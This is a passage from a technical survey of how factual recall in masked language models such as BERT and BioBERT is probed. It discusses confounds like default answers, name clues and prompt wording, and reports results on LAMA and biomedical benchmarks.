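Suppose a model gives "influenza" a probability of 0.20 in "Amantadine treats ___". If the probability is 0.18 with the drug hidden, the difference in natural log probability is only 0.1, and the model would have said "influenza" for almost any drug. If it is 0.01 with the drug hidden, the difference is 3.0, and the answer depends on the drug's name. One weakness of this test is that the model may treat the hidden subject as a pronoun such as "he" or "it". Youssef and colleagues describe a variant, first used on GPT-3, that replaces the subject with "NA". Another option is to average the probabilities over many real subjects.

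Some templates do well on LAMA only because their default answers suit the test. When asked where people worked, BERT-large scored 11.0% with "[subject] used to work in ___" and 40.3% with "[subject] was born in ___". People do often work where they were born, but the second template's default cities also matched LAMA's answers much more closely. Zhong and colleagues report a similar effect from adding "a" to the end of "[subject] has the position of". BERT-base then answered "bishop" for 50.9% of people instead of 9.5%, and its accuracy doubled from 8.0% to 16.1%, although only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

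The simplest control is the majority guess, which testers should calculate separately for each relation. On the religion of a person or group, BERT-base scored 0.6% with LAMA's template and 59.8% with a reworded one. Always giving the most common religion scores 53.7%, so the higher score does not show that the model had stored many of these facts. Subtracting the majority guess from a model's score does not isolate recall, because the model may also have stored some of the facts with common answers. Testers can learn more by reporting accuracy separately for the probes with less common answers, or by balancing the answers as BEAR does.

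A model can also score higher by learning only what type of answer to give. Cao and colleagues put ten example facts in front of each LAMA probe, none of which contained the right answer, and BERT-large's P@1 rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. They then ranked the correct answer only against other candidates of its type, such as other cities. With the examples added, it moved up in 33% of the probes and down in 31%, about what chance would produce, so the examples had not helped BERT choose among answers of the same type.

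Candidate lists remove that kind of gain but allow a different shortcut. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites a hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues that a model picks from such a list by similarity, much like a search for the word vector nearest to the subject's. One way to check for this is to use wrong answers that are harder to rule out. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses both hard and random sets of candidates to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues. A model that finds the right answer only among random candidates probably has just a loose association.

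### Clues in the subject's name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, tested BERT-base on the native language of five French-speaking actors. It predicted "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane. Jean is a typical French name, so BERT could have guessed the right answer for Marais from his name alone, and that answer is weak evidence that it had stored anything about him.

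To see how much of the LAMA score came from such clues, Poerner and colleagues removed probes in two steps. They first deleted every probe whose subject contains the answer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of all probes and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT about each part of a person's name, with prompts like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". They deleted the original probe if the correct answer was among BERT's top three for any part of the name. They did the same for birthplaces, places of death and nationalities, and called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". The table gives P@1 in percent.

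| Model | All probes | Answer not in the name | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| E-BERT-replace (base size) | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The last row helps rule out the explanation that the remaining facts were simply harder. E-BERT-replace is the same BERT, but it receives a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links in place of the subject's name. It couldn't use the spelling of the name, and its score hardly changed. However, *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists T-REx scores for six models trained specially to hold more facts, and all six dropped by 6 to 9 points on LAMA-UHN.

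Zhong and colleagues found that, with these clues gone, BERT-base scored 21.8% on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN using hand-written templates, below the majority guess at 23.8%. BERT may still have stored a fair number of facts, since it could be right on different probes from the majority guess. The majority guess also has the advantage of being calculated from known answers.

Zhong and colleagues measured name clues without using a language model at all. They took a separate set of Wikidata facts and counted how often each word in a subject's name went with each answer. From these counts they built a simple classifier:

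P(o | s, r) = P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …,

where o is the answer, r the relation, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens in the subject's name s. It scored 24.6% on LAMA, compared with 17.3% for always giving the most common answer in the same training facts. On manufacturers the gap was 62.0% to 8.9%. It had learned, for instance, that a subject with "football" in its name is usually a member of FIFA.

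This classifier would make a good control for specialist names, which often carry more information than people's names do. Drugs with names ending in "-vir" are antivirals, so a model can guess that such a drug treats a viral infection without having read about it.

Filtering by name deletes the probe about Jean Marais even if BERT had learned his native language from his biography, so a low score on LAMA-UHN can understate recall. The filter also relies on one model's associations. Further training can create new associations, so a tester should run the filter on both the original and the further-trained model and remove a probe if either can answer it from the name.

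### Prompts that learn the answers

Zhong and colleagues ran AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT-base with random weights to measure how many answers the two methods pick up from the facts used to tune them. The copy had not been trained on any text, so any fact it appeared to recall had to come from the tuning.

OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the facts right with the untrained network and 50.8% with the real BERT. Nearly all the untrained network's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. Fine-tuning the networks on the same facts gave similar results, 19.8% and 51.9%. Stored facts may not account for all of the difference of about 31 points between the OptiPrompt scores, because prompt tuning may also exploit patterns in the tuning facts better with a trained model.

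Passing the random-network control doesn't prove that a prompt has learned nothing. AutoPrompt scored 0% with the untrained network, but with pretrained BERT its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations, including "jazz" for genre and "IBM" for employer.

Zhong and colleagues also divided LAMA's 34,039 facts by difficulty. They called a fact easy if it could be predicted by their word-count classifier or by a BERT whose weights or input vectors had been randomized before fine-tuning. By this definition, 10,546 facts were easy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

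| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points on the easy facts and only 2 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 34 on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones, so it probably did bring out some facts that the hand-written templates had not.

The random-network control is necessary whenever a test trains something extra on top of the model, such as the new output layers that Wallat and colleagues used for fine-tuned models. Tests that use only hand-written templates don't need it.

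### Answers suggested by the rest of the input

*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) added the matching Wikipedia passage after each of LAMA's short templates. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 1.4% to 98.1% on dates of birth, and from 30.5% to 63.6% over all the facts tested. These gains came from reading the answers in the passages, which is a useful ability but a different one from recall.

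A passage can help a model predict the answer even when the answer is hidden wherever it occurs. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test in which a search program chose the passages. BERT-large's accuracy was 30.4% with no passage, 41.4% with one, and 35.7% with the answer hidden in the passage. The remaining benefit came mainly from passages in which BERT could predict the hidden word. Those passages raised accuracy by 21 points, while the others raised it by 7.

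Other words can also lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise give. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze put a wrong word and a question mark in front of probes that BERT-large had answered correctly. BERT completes "Birds can ___" with "fly", but "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell from 100% on about 7,000 T-REx facts.

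| Word added before the probe | Example | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___ | 22.1 |
| Correct answer to another probe | Somalia? Munich is located in ___ | 48.3 |
| Wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | Prussia? Munich is located in ___ | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | – | 41.2 |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT matches patterns more than it recalls facts. That may be too strong, since a word in the input could override a stored fact. But the result matters for any probe made from a real sentence. In "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", BERT answers "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem". Similarly, a car complaint that mentions the brakes early could lead a model to answer "brakes" later, whether or not that is correct.

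Misleading passages affect BERT less when a separator stands between the passage and the probe. When Petroni, Lewis and colleagues added misleading passages about other subjects, BERT lost 0.5 points with its usual separator and 12.4 points without it. Complaints and hospital notes are continuous text, so probes made from them don't have this protection.

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT's answers depend on what the template says about the subject, by adding "not" to LAMA's templates. BERT-large gave the same first answer for 45% of the T-REx facts in the main group and 54% in another. It gave "Plato" a higher probability when "Platonism is named after ___" changed to "Platonism is not named after ___". A model that links Platonism with Plato can pass the original probe without having stored how the two are related. Negation is an imprecise test for this because BERT handles "not"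 badly in general. Youssef and colleagues describe a better control by Dong and colleagues, which compares the probability of the answer under the correct relation and under a wrong one. For amantadine and influenza, a tester could compare "treats" with "causes".

### Answers that change with the wording

If a model has stored a fact, it should give the same answer however the tester words the question. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates that express each of 38 relations in several ways. The models chose from a list of each relation's possible answers. The table gives the percentage of facts they got right.

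| Model | LAMA's wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 22.5 | 60.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 16.4 | 56.2 |
| Majority guess | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.2 |

BERT-large scores between 29.5% and 65.7%, depending on how the tester treats answers that change with the wording. The low figure is probably too strict, because one awkward template is enough to make a fact count as unknown. The high figure is too generous, because each relation has almost nine templates, and nine independent guesses from a list of 25 answers would include the right one 31% of the time.

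Requiring the same answer under every wording doesn't rule out default answers either, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. This is why the majority guess beats both RoBERTa models in the column for facts answered correctly under every wording. BERT-large attributed Yahoo Messenger to Microsoft under all three templates shown by Elazar and colleagues. Agreement is still somewhat related to accuracy. For facts that BERT-large got right at least once, 65% of the pairs of wordings produced the same answer, compared with 48% for facts it never got right.

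### Stored facts that a probe misses

The evidence that probes understate what a model has learned is about as strong as the evidence that they overstate it. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[subject] is ___ citizen", which calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the listed answers are countries. BERT-base scored 0.0% on 966 probes with this template and 41.5% with "[subject] is a citizen of ___". Always giving the most common country would score about 10%, so default answers can't account for most of the difference, although guesses based on surnames may account for some of it.

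A model may also give a wrong answer because it has learned the fact under another name for the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, found that BERT-large named Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". They tried up to five names for each subject in LAMA. For each of the four models they tested, on average fewer than 40% of answers stayed the same under every name. Brand names and abbreviations would cause the same problem in medical text.

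An incomplete answer list also lowers the score, because correct answers missing from the database are marked wrong. The further-trained model may give more of these answers than the original, so it is worth checking a sample of both models' "wrong" answers by hand.

A model can also encode a fact that its output layer fails to produce, as with Rocky Balboa's birthplace, so some researchers don't use that layer. Youssef and colleagues describe a method by Meng and colleagues that trains a model to match the two halves of ordinary sentences, then compares its vector for a probe with its vectors for a fixed set of answers. This training may reveal facts that the output layer misses, but it could also teach the model new ones, so researchers should run the same procedure on an untrained network for comparison.

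Recent studies of models that write text report similar findings. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that a model can rank the correct answer above the wrong ones and still fail to produce it, even after many attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies recall as the main limit on factual accuracy. *On the Tip of the Tongue* gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and checks whether it can supply the rest. Because that token is a hint, the test also tries the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. If the correct answer's first token helps more than the others, the model had probably stored the answer. A similar test might work for masked models when an answer has several tokens.

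The two kinds of error don't reliably cancel out. A relation with a poor template and few name clues will score too low, and one where the model's default answer often happens to be right will score too high, so even the ranking of relations in a results table can be misleading.

### Errors that further training can make larger

These errors affect the scores before and after further training differently, because the training changes both the model's default answers and how well it handles a given template. They would matter less if they affected both scores equally.

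Prompt wording already affects comparisons between models. In the 2022 experiments, BERT-large averaged 23.5% with the worst wording for each relation and 46.7% with the best. On the relation that covers which languages a person speaks, its scores ranged from 3.9% to 65.4%. The ranking of the four models changed with the wording on 97% of the relations. To reduce this effect, Cao and colleagues averaged each model's results over several wordings and several names for each subject. They ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of 20 relations. The most common ranking appeared in only 5.5% of the sets when they used one random wording and name at a time, and in 68.5% when they averaged. A stable ranking can still be unfair if most of the wordings suit one model.

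A higher score after further training may not mean that a model has learned new facts. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on template sentences for three relations and tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right under every wording rose from 27.3% to 30.9%, and reached 33.2% when they also penalized it for answering differently to different wordings. Practice with short factual sentences most likely made facts it already held easier to recall. The penalty on its own, without masked-word training, raised agreement between wordings from 58.2% to 80.8% but lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 16.9%.

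Further training changes a model's default answers because word frequencies differ in the new text. If a collection of hospital notes mentions influenza constantly, training on it will make "influenza" a more likely answer to "[drug] treats ___", whatever the drug. The score will rise if influenza is a common correct answer in the test and fall if it is rare. Calculating g(o) before and after training shows how much the defaults have changed.

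Further training can also make a model better at using clues in names. A model trained on text about many drugs ending in "-vir" may learn what the ending means and then answer correctly about drugs that the text never mentions. This is useful, but it isn't recall of a fact about those drugs.

Further training can also hide real learning. Cao and colleagues trained several copies of the same models on 99,000 sentences each. Some copies got only web text, some only Wikipedia passages stating LAMA's facts, and others a mixture. The table gives P@1 in percent.

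| Further training | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.1 | 16.9 |
| Web text only | 30.5 | 33.1 | 15.2 |
| 20% fact-stating passages | 35.8 | 39.6 | 22.0 |
| Fact-stating passages only | 40.2 | 42.5 | 26.8 |

With 20% fact-stating passages, BERT-base finished below its original score but 5.2 points above the copy given the same amount of training on web text alone. The roughly 20,000 relevant sentences therefore helped, while the rest of the training did damage. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed that benefit. GPT-2 also lost a little when trained further on web text, even though it was first trained on text of that kind, so unfamiliar text can't explain all of the damage.

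A second copy trained for just as long on unrelated text is therefore a valuable control, but it doesn't show how much of the 5.2-point gain comes from learning facts. The Wikipedia passages contained LAMA's facts, but they also had much the same common answers and phrasing as LAMA, so some of the gain may come from better guessing.

| Error | Effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Default or common answers | Too high if they are common in the test, too low if rare | Hide the subject; majority guess; balanced answers |
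| Learning only the type of answer | Gain too high | Rank among answers of the same type |
| Clues in the subject's name | Too high | Name filter; word-count classifier |
| Trained prompt or output layer | Too high | Network with random weights |
| Other words in the input | Either | Hide the subject or the clues; misprimed probes |
| Association without the relation | Too high | Same probe with a wrong relation |
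| Poor wording or unfamiliar name | Too low | Several wordings and names, chosen in advance |
| Incomplete answer list | Too low | Hand check of "wrong" answers |
| Fact lost at the output layer | Too low | Test of earlier layers |
| General effects of extra training | Either | Copy trained equally long on unrelated text |

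## Biomedical models tested on facts from databases

Biomedicine is a good field for testing whether further training teaches facts, because its databases list millions of them and several masked models have been trained on its literature. BERT and BioBERT offer the cleanest comparison, because BioBERT starts from BERT's weights, keeps its vocabulary and trains further on biomedical papers, mostly abstracts from the PubMed index. Lewis, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Language Models for Biomedical and Clinical Tasks*, put this extra training at well over a million steps. Any difference between the two models' scores should therefore come from the extra training, though not necessarily from new facts.

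### BioLAMA

*Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced BioLAMA, a biomedical counterpart to LAMA with about 49,000 triples in 36 relations. About 22,000 come from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) and mostly concern the effects of chemicals on genes, proteins and diseases. Another 21,200 come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges more than 150 medical vocabularies, and 5,800 come from Wikidata. Sung and colleagues used 40% of the triples to train prompts, 10% to choose among them and 50% for testing.

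They removed triples whose subject contains the object, and cut back each relation's most frequent answers until none was more common than the fifth most frequent. Many subjects have several correct objects, so P@k (called Acc@k in the paper) counts a model as correct if any of its top k answers matches one of them. Answers average 4.5 tokens, and the models had to generate them without a candidate list, filling up to ten masked positions in order of confidence.

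The table gives P@1 and P@5 in percent. Experts wrote the first kind of prompt, and OptiPrompt tuned the second kind on the training triples.

| Facts from | Prompts | BERT | BioBERT | Bio-LM | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTD | Hand-written | 0.06 / 1.20 | 0.42 / 3.25 | 1.77 / 7.30 | 11.13 |
| CTD | Trained | 3.56 / 6.97 | 4.82 / 9.74 | 2.99 / 10.19 | 11.13 |
| UMLS | Hand-written | 0.82 / 1.99 | 1.16 / 3.82 | 3.44 / 8.88 | 9.67 |
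| UMLS | Trained | 1.44 / 3.65 | 5.08 / 13.28 | 8.25 / 20.19 | 9.67 |
| Wikidata | Hand-written | 1.16 / 6.04 | 3.67 / 11.20 | 11.97 / 25.92 | 5.76 |
| Wikidata | Trained | 3.29 / 8.13 | 4.21 / 12.91 | 10.60 / 25.15 | 5.76 |
| Average | Hand-written | 0.86 / 3.08 | 1.75 / 6.09 | 5.72 / 14.03 | 8.85 |
| Average | Trained | 2.76 / 6.25 | 4.70 / 11.98 | 7.28 / 18.51 | 8.85 |

(BERT's three P@1 scores with hand-written prompts average 0.68, not the 0.86 that the paper reports, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.)

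BioBERT beat BERT on every source, with both kinds of prompt and on both measures. With hand-written prompts, its average P@1 was double BERT's, but that is only about nine more correct answers per thousand probes.

#### Where BioBERT's score came from

The results for individual relations weaken the case that BioBERT improved by learning new facts. Sung and colleagues report results for 34 relations, and with hand-written prompts BioBERT had a P@1 of zero on 18 of them. Its two highest scores were both for relations about the symptoms of diseases, one from Wikidata (11.9%) and one from UMLS (10.9%). These relations account for 65% of its Wikidata average and 59% of its UMLS average, respectively. A default answer like "pain" or "fever" is also most likely to be right when the question is about symptoms. The paper doesn't give BERT's scores by relation, so it is unclear how much of BioBERT's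 improvement came from symptoms.

The gain with trained prompts is larger, but some of it may have come from the training triples. When asked which pathways a gene belongs to, BioBERT never ranked the right answer first with hand-written prompts, but did so 16.7% of the time with trained prompts. The hand-written template may have been poor, or the trained prompt may have learned the relation's common answers. Zhong and colleagues' random-network control would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but Sung and colleagues don't report running it.

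No model's average score reached that of the majority guess, even though Sung and colleagues had already reduced the share of the most common answers. Bio-LM was the only model to beat the majority guess on any source, and it did so only on Wikidata. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since the majority guess starts with a name from the database, while a model has to spell one out. Still, the scores are low enough that default answers could explain them.

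Sung and colleagues tested directly for default answers by measuring prompt bias, which was above 0.6 for all three models. BERT had the highest, so further training may have made BioBERT's answers depend slightly more on the subject. They also made ten versions of the test by replacing the subjects with random synonyms, and calculated the standard deviation of P@5 across them. BERT's P@5 varied least, but Sung and colleagues attributed this to its strong default answers.

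Bio-LM's answers show both behaviours. These are its top five with trained prompts:

| Question | Subject | Answers, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases linked to exposure | Lomefloxacin | Hypertension, hepatitis, cancer, asthma, diabetes |
| Diseases linked to exposure | Cefditoren | Hypertension, hepatitis, diabetes, cancer, asthma |
| Standard drug treatment | Influenza | Zanamivir, interferon, peramivir, "oseltamivir or peramivir", doxycycline |
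| Standard drug treatment | Haverhill fever | Doxycycline, ciprofloxacin, penicillin, erythromycin, azithromycin |

The first two subjects are different antibiotics, but the predictions for both are the same five diseases in a slightly different order. The answers about treatment do depend on the disease, with antivirals first for a viral infection and antibiotics first for a bacterial one. On the treatment relation, Bio-LM had a P@1 of 22.5% with the hand-written prompt, which is some of the best evidence of recall in the benchmark.

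Some answers can still be guessed from the subject's name. For example, Bio-LM predicted "DICER1 gene" as the gene associated with DICER1 syndrome. The filter didn't remove this question because the full answer, including the word "gene", isn't part of the subject.

#### Whether the training text stated the facts

Sung and colleagues also ran BEST, a search tool that looks up the subject and the relation in PubMed and returns the biomedical names it finds. It averaged 5.2% at P@1 and 11.6% at P@5, close to BioBERT with trained prompts. On questions about which drug treats a disease, BEST had a right answer in its top five 47.2% of the time, compared with 4.1% for BioBERT with a hand-written prompt.

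BioBERT trained on PubMed, and for that relation at least, the literature connects many of the drugs with their diseases, so missing text can't be the main reason for its low score. Perhaps BioBERT never stored the links, or stored them but couldn't produce the drugs' names, which BERT's vocabulary tends to split into many pieces. Bio-LM, which has a vocabulary built from PubMed, had a P@5 of 39.8% on the same question.

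Sung and colleagues think this vocabulary may explain why Bio-LM did better than BioBERT overall. It may well have helped, but the models differ in many other ways. Lewis and colleagues, who made Bio-LM, used RoBERTa's design, batches of 8,192 passages and nearly 14 billion words of abstracts and full articles. They also started from random weights whenever they changed the vocabulary. The Bio-LM in BioLAMA was therefore not made by further training an existing model, so its lead isn't evidence of what such training adds.

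### MedLAMA and Contrastive-Probe

In the same year, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Rewire-then-Probe*, released a second benchmark, MedLAMA. It has 19 relations from UMLS with 1,000 probes each, and no probe in common with BioLAMA. Only 2.6% of the answers are single tokens. Meng and colleagues first tried existing methods, with these results for P@1 in percent:

| Method | BERT | BioBERT | BlueBERT |
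|---|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps, most confident first | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Fill gaps left to right, then correct | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Rank all names by average log probability | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Contrastive-Probe | 1.95 | 3.28 | 4.87 |

The first two methods allowed at most five tokens, so they could not produce longer names. They also let the model write anything that fits the sentence. For what a lymphatic disorder "may have", BlueBERT (another BERT trained further on biomedical text) produced "manifestations" and "relapses", which fit the sentence but are useless as answers. The third method can only return names from the database, but it ranked every name in the benchmark, whatever its type. Meng and colleagues found that it does far worse when the list isn't restricted to the right type. Models built to generate text did no better, with a P@1 of 0.7% at most.

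#### How Contrastive-Probe works

Contrastive-Probe, the method Meng and colleagues propose, doesn't ask the model to write anything. It compares vectors:

1. Take 10,000 ordinary sentences, from PubMed for the biomedical models, and cut off roughly the second half of each. "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes the query "Social-distancing largely [gap]" and the answer "reduces coronavirus infections".
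2. Train the model briefly so that its vector for each query is close to the vector for the matching answer and far from the others in the batch.
3. Turn each fact into a query, such as "Elvitegravir may prevent [gap]", and compute its vector.
4. Compute a vector for every name in the benchmark and rank the names by how close they are to the query.

The loss in the second step is

L = − Σ log [ exp(cos(f(qᵢ), f(aᵢ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(qᵢ), f(xⱼ)) / τ) ],

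where qᵢ and aᵢ are the two halves of a sentence, f gives the model's vector for a text, cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and the xⱼ are the texts in the batch. The constant τ, about 0.03, makes small differences in closeness count for more.

The procedure takes less than a minute on two graphics cards. Meng and colleagues argue that it brings out facts a model already holds instead of teaching it new ones. Ten different random sets of sentences gave similar results, and so did sentences from Wikipedia, so the facts probably did not come from the sentences. The training could still make the model good at matching similar strings. In fact, PubMedBERT, cut down to its first three layers, did best on the relation "associated morphology of", which includes a fact linking "posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula" to "traumatic arteriovenous fistula".

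#### Scores on the full and hard sets

Meng and colleagues therefore made a hard set by removing the probes whose wording overlaps with the answers. The table gives P@1 and P@10 in percent.

| Model | Full set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.95 / 6.96 | 0.67 / 3.27 |
| ClinicalBERT | 1.83 / 8.64 | 0.71 / 5.45 |
| BioBERT | 3.28 / 15.46 | 2.14 / 12.59 |
| SciBERT | 3.64 / 18.11 | 2.14 / 14.64 |
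| BlueBERT | 4.87 / 19.87 | 4.12 / 18.18 |
| PubMedBERT | 5.71 / 24.31 | 4.49 / 21.74 |
| SapBERT | 7.80 / 30.41 | 5.15 / 26.09 |

BioBERT's lead over BERT is no smaller on the hard set (9.3 points of P@10) than on the full set (8.5), so overlap between names can't explain it. The two models are less closely matched here than in BioLAMA, because this BERT ignores capital letters and BioBERT doesn't, but that is unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

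Better recognition of answer types might explain more of it. The search covers names of every type, so a model that only places gene names near questions about genes will rule out most of the wrong answers. Meng and colleagues don't report a majority-guess baseline or a ranking within each type, either of which would have helped to check this.

SapBERT's score supports the same conclusion. SapBERT is PubMedBERT with extra training that teaches it to give similar vectors to different names for the same UMLS entity. That training contains no statements about what treats or causes what, yet P@10 rose from 24.3% to 30.4%. A model can evidently gain several points on this probe by learning which names refer to the same entity.

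Another weakness is that Meng and colleagues stopped the matching practice after 200 steps for every model, even though they note that the best stopping point differs between models and between relations.

An earlier test shows how much scores can rise when the answer's name appears in the question. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Biomedical Pretrained Language Models with Knowledge*, wrote 143,771 probes from UMLS across 922 relations, using little more than the relation's name as the template ("apraclonidine may prevent ___"). SciBERT had the answer in its top five for 13.9% of probes when the answer was part of the question, and for 1.0% when it was not. Yuan and colleagues' own model, KeBioLM, did best on probes without the answer in the question, at 1.5%, but it had the unusual advantage of starting with entity vectors computed from UMLS triples, the same source as the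 test.

#### The expert check

Meng and colleagues suspected that UMLS leaves out many correct answers. They took PubMedBERT's top ten answers to 15 probes and asked a cell biologist to rate all 150 from 1 to 5. UMLS listed 13 of them (8.67%) as correct, while the biologist gave 33 (22%) the top rating.

The paper labels both figures as accuracy in the top ten, but they are shares of the 150 answers, not of the 15 probes, so they aren't comparable with PubMedBERT's 24.31% in the table. On average, each probe had about 2.2 good answers among its ten instead of 0.9.

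Some of the 20 extra answers are also weak evidence of recall. One probe asks what "refractory monomorphic post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder" may have. UMLS lists swollen lymph nodes, an aggressive course and spread outside the nodes. The biologist also accepted "early post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder" and several other variations on the name in the question. At least four of the 20 answers come from this probe. In another probe, about the gene that encodes the protein tuberin, the answer "tuberin" got full marks. Incomplete answer lists are a problem, but judging answers too generously can bring back the name clues that the hard set was meant to remove.

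### Training on hospital notes

ClinicalBERT is the exception in the MedLAMA table. Like BioBERT, it was trained further on medical text, but it scores barely higher than BERT. Its further training used MIMIC-III, about half a billion words of notes on intensive-care patients.

How bad this result is depends on which version of the model Meng and colleagues used, and they don't say. Lewis and colleagues describe a version that starts from BioBERT and adds 150,000 training steps on the notes. If Meng and colleagues used that one, training on the notes cut P@10 from 15.5% to 8.6% and undid most of the gain from training on the papers. If they used a version that starts from BERT, the notes added less than two points. Either way, training on a lot of medical text did little to improve recall of these medical facts.

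The most likely reason is that the notes don't state these facts. Seven of MedLAMA's 19 relations are about genes or their products, and a doctor writing up a patient on a ventilator has no reason to mention which gene encodes which protein. If so, ClinicalBERT is a naturally occurring version of the control that Cao and colleagues ran with web text. The control is imperfect because hospital notes also differ from papers in style, and a model trained on clipped phrases may do worse on full-sentence probes.

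#### Asking about symptoms

Symptoms are a fairer test because hospital notes mention them often. In *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model and Electronic Health Record*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested several models on the symptoms of 240 diseases. They first used a short template alone, then put text from a patient's note in front of it, starting with a segment that contained the correct symptom and adding others one by one. The table gives P@1 and P@5 in percent.

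| Model | Template only | With the correct symptom's segment | Average over all lengths of note |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.3 / 16.1 | 10.8 / 22.6 | 6.9 / 19.8 |
| BioBERT | 10.0 / 28.9 | 22.8 / 51.7 | 12.4 / 38.2 |
| RoBERTa | 11.0 / 21.8 | 11.9 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, further trained on papers | 9.4 / 24.3 | 17.2 / 46.2 | 10.0 / 33.8 |

The last two rows are a second before-and-after pair with an unchanged vocabulary, but their results with the template only differ from the first pair's. After half a million further training steps on biomedical papers, RoBERTa was slightly worse at P@1 and slightly better at P@5. The diseases have an average of 14 recorded symptoms each, so "pain" or "fever" will often count as correct, and RoBERTa may have had better default answers than BERT before the further training.

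The model labels are in some doubt, though. *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing* (Yao, Cao and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 12 models, reports 13.4% and 28.1% for the further-trained RoBERTa. The first paper reports the same numbers for the version with its own vocabulary, which started from random weights. If the follow-up's labels are correct, further training gave RoBERTa a small gain on both measures.

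The rise in scores when the segment is present is mostly copying, as Yao and colleagues recognise. To test for an effect beyond copying, they tracked how the target symptom's rank changed as they added other symptoms. When the next segment added a correct symptom, the target rose by an average of 2.1 places in BioBERT and 1.0 in BERT. When it added a wrong one, the target fell by an average of 1.0 places in BioBERT and 0.8 in BERT. In the follow-up, they repeated this with a wrong symptom as the target. For BioBERT, adding a correct symptom raised a correct target in 32% of cases, but a wrong target in only 10%.

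Yao and colleagues conclude that the models understand the facts rather than just copy them. The pattern rules out the crudest copying, but a runny nose and a blocked nose occur together whatever the disease, so a model could pass by linking symptoms with one another. Keeping the note and changing the disease in the template would test this. Negation in a note can also lower the rank of a correct answer. In one printed case, a note says that a patient has no fevers, and "fever", a correct answer for the disease, dropped from first place to sixth.

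The follow-up also tested ClinicalBERT. Given only the template, its P@1 for symptoms was 1.4%, compared with 22.7% for BioBERT, even though ClinicalBERT's training text is full of symptoms. When note text preceded the template, ClinicalBERT scored 39.1% and BioBERT 40.7%. So missing facts may not be ClinicalBERT's main problem with symptoms. The notes it was trained on would rarely contain a sentence like "nasal polyp has symptoms such as", and the model may just handle that wording badly.

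### Claims about COVID-19

BioBERT does not always outperform BERT. For *CoVERT*, Mohr, Wührl and Klinger (2022) collected 300 tweets that make a medical claim related to COVID-19, such as that it causes heart inflammation. Three crowdworkers with a background in biology or medicine checked each claim online. Mohr and colleagues then turned the claims into BioLAMA-style probes with the object hidden. The table gives P@1 and P@5 in percent.

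| Crowdworkers' verdict | Claims | BERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 198 | 4.60 / 10.79 | 1.59 / 5.56 |
| Refuted | 66 | 3.62 / 6.57 | 2.17 / 5.00 |
| Not enough information | 36 | 0.00 / 7.07 | 0.00 / 25.18 |

Mohr and colleagues suggest that BioBERT's training on technical prose is a poor match for how people write on Twitter. That may be so, but BERT's lead on supported claims comes to only about six tweets.

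The table shows more clearly that a correct completion can be weak evidence that a model knows a fact. BERT completed refuted claims nearly as often as supported ones, and BioBERT's P@1 was higher on the refuted claims. BERT also finished training in 2018, before COVID-19 existed, so its correct answers about the disease's effects were guesses. An answer like "inflammation" is likely to be right after "causes" in a medical sentence.

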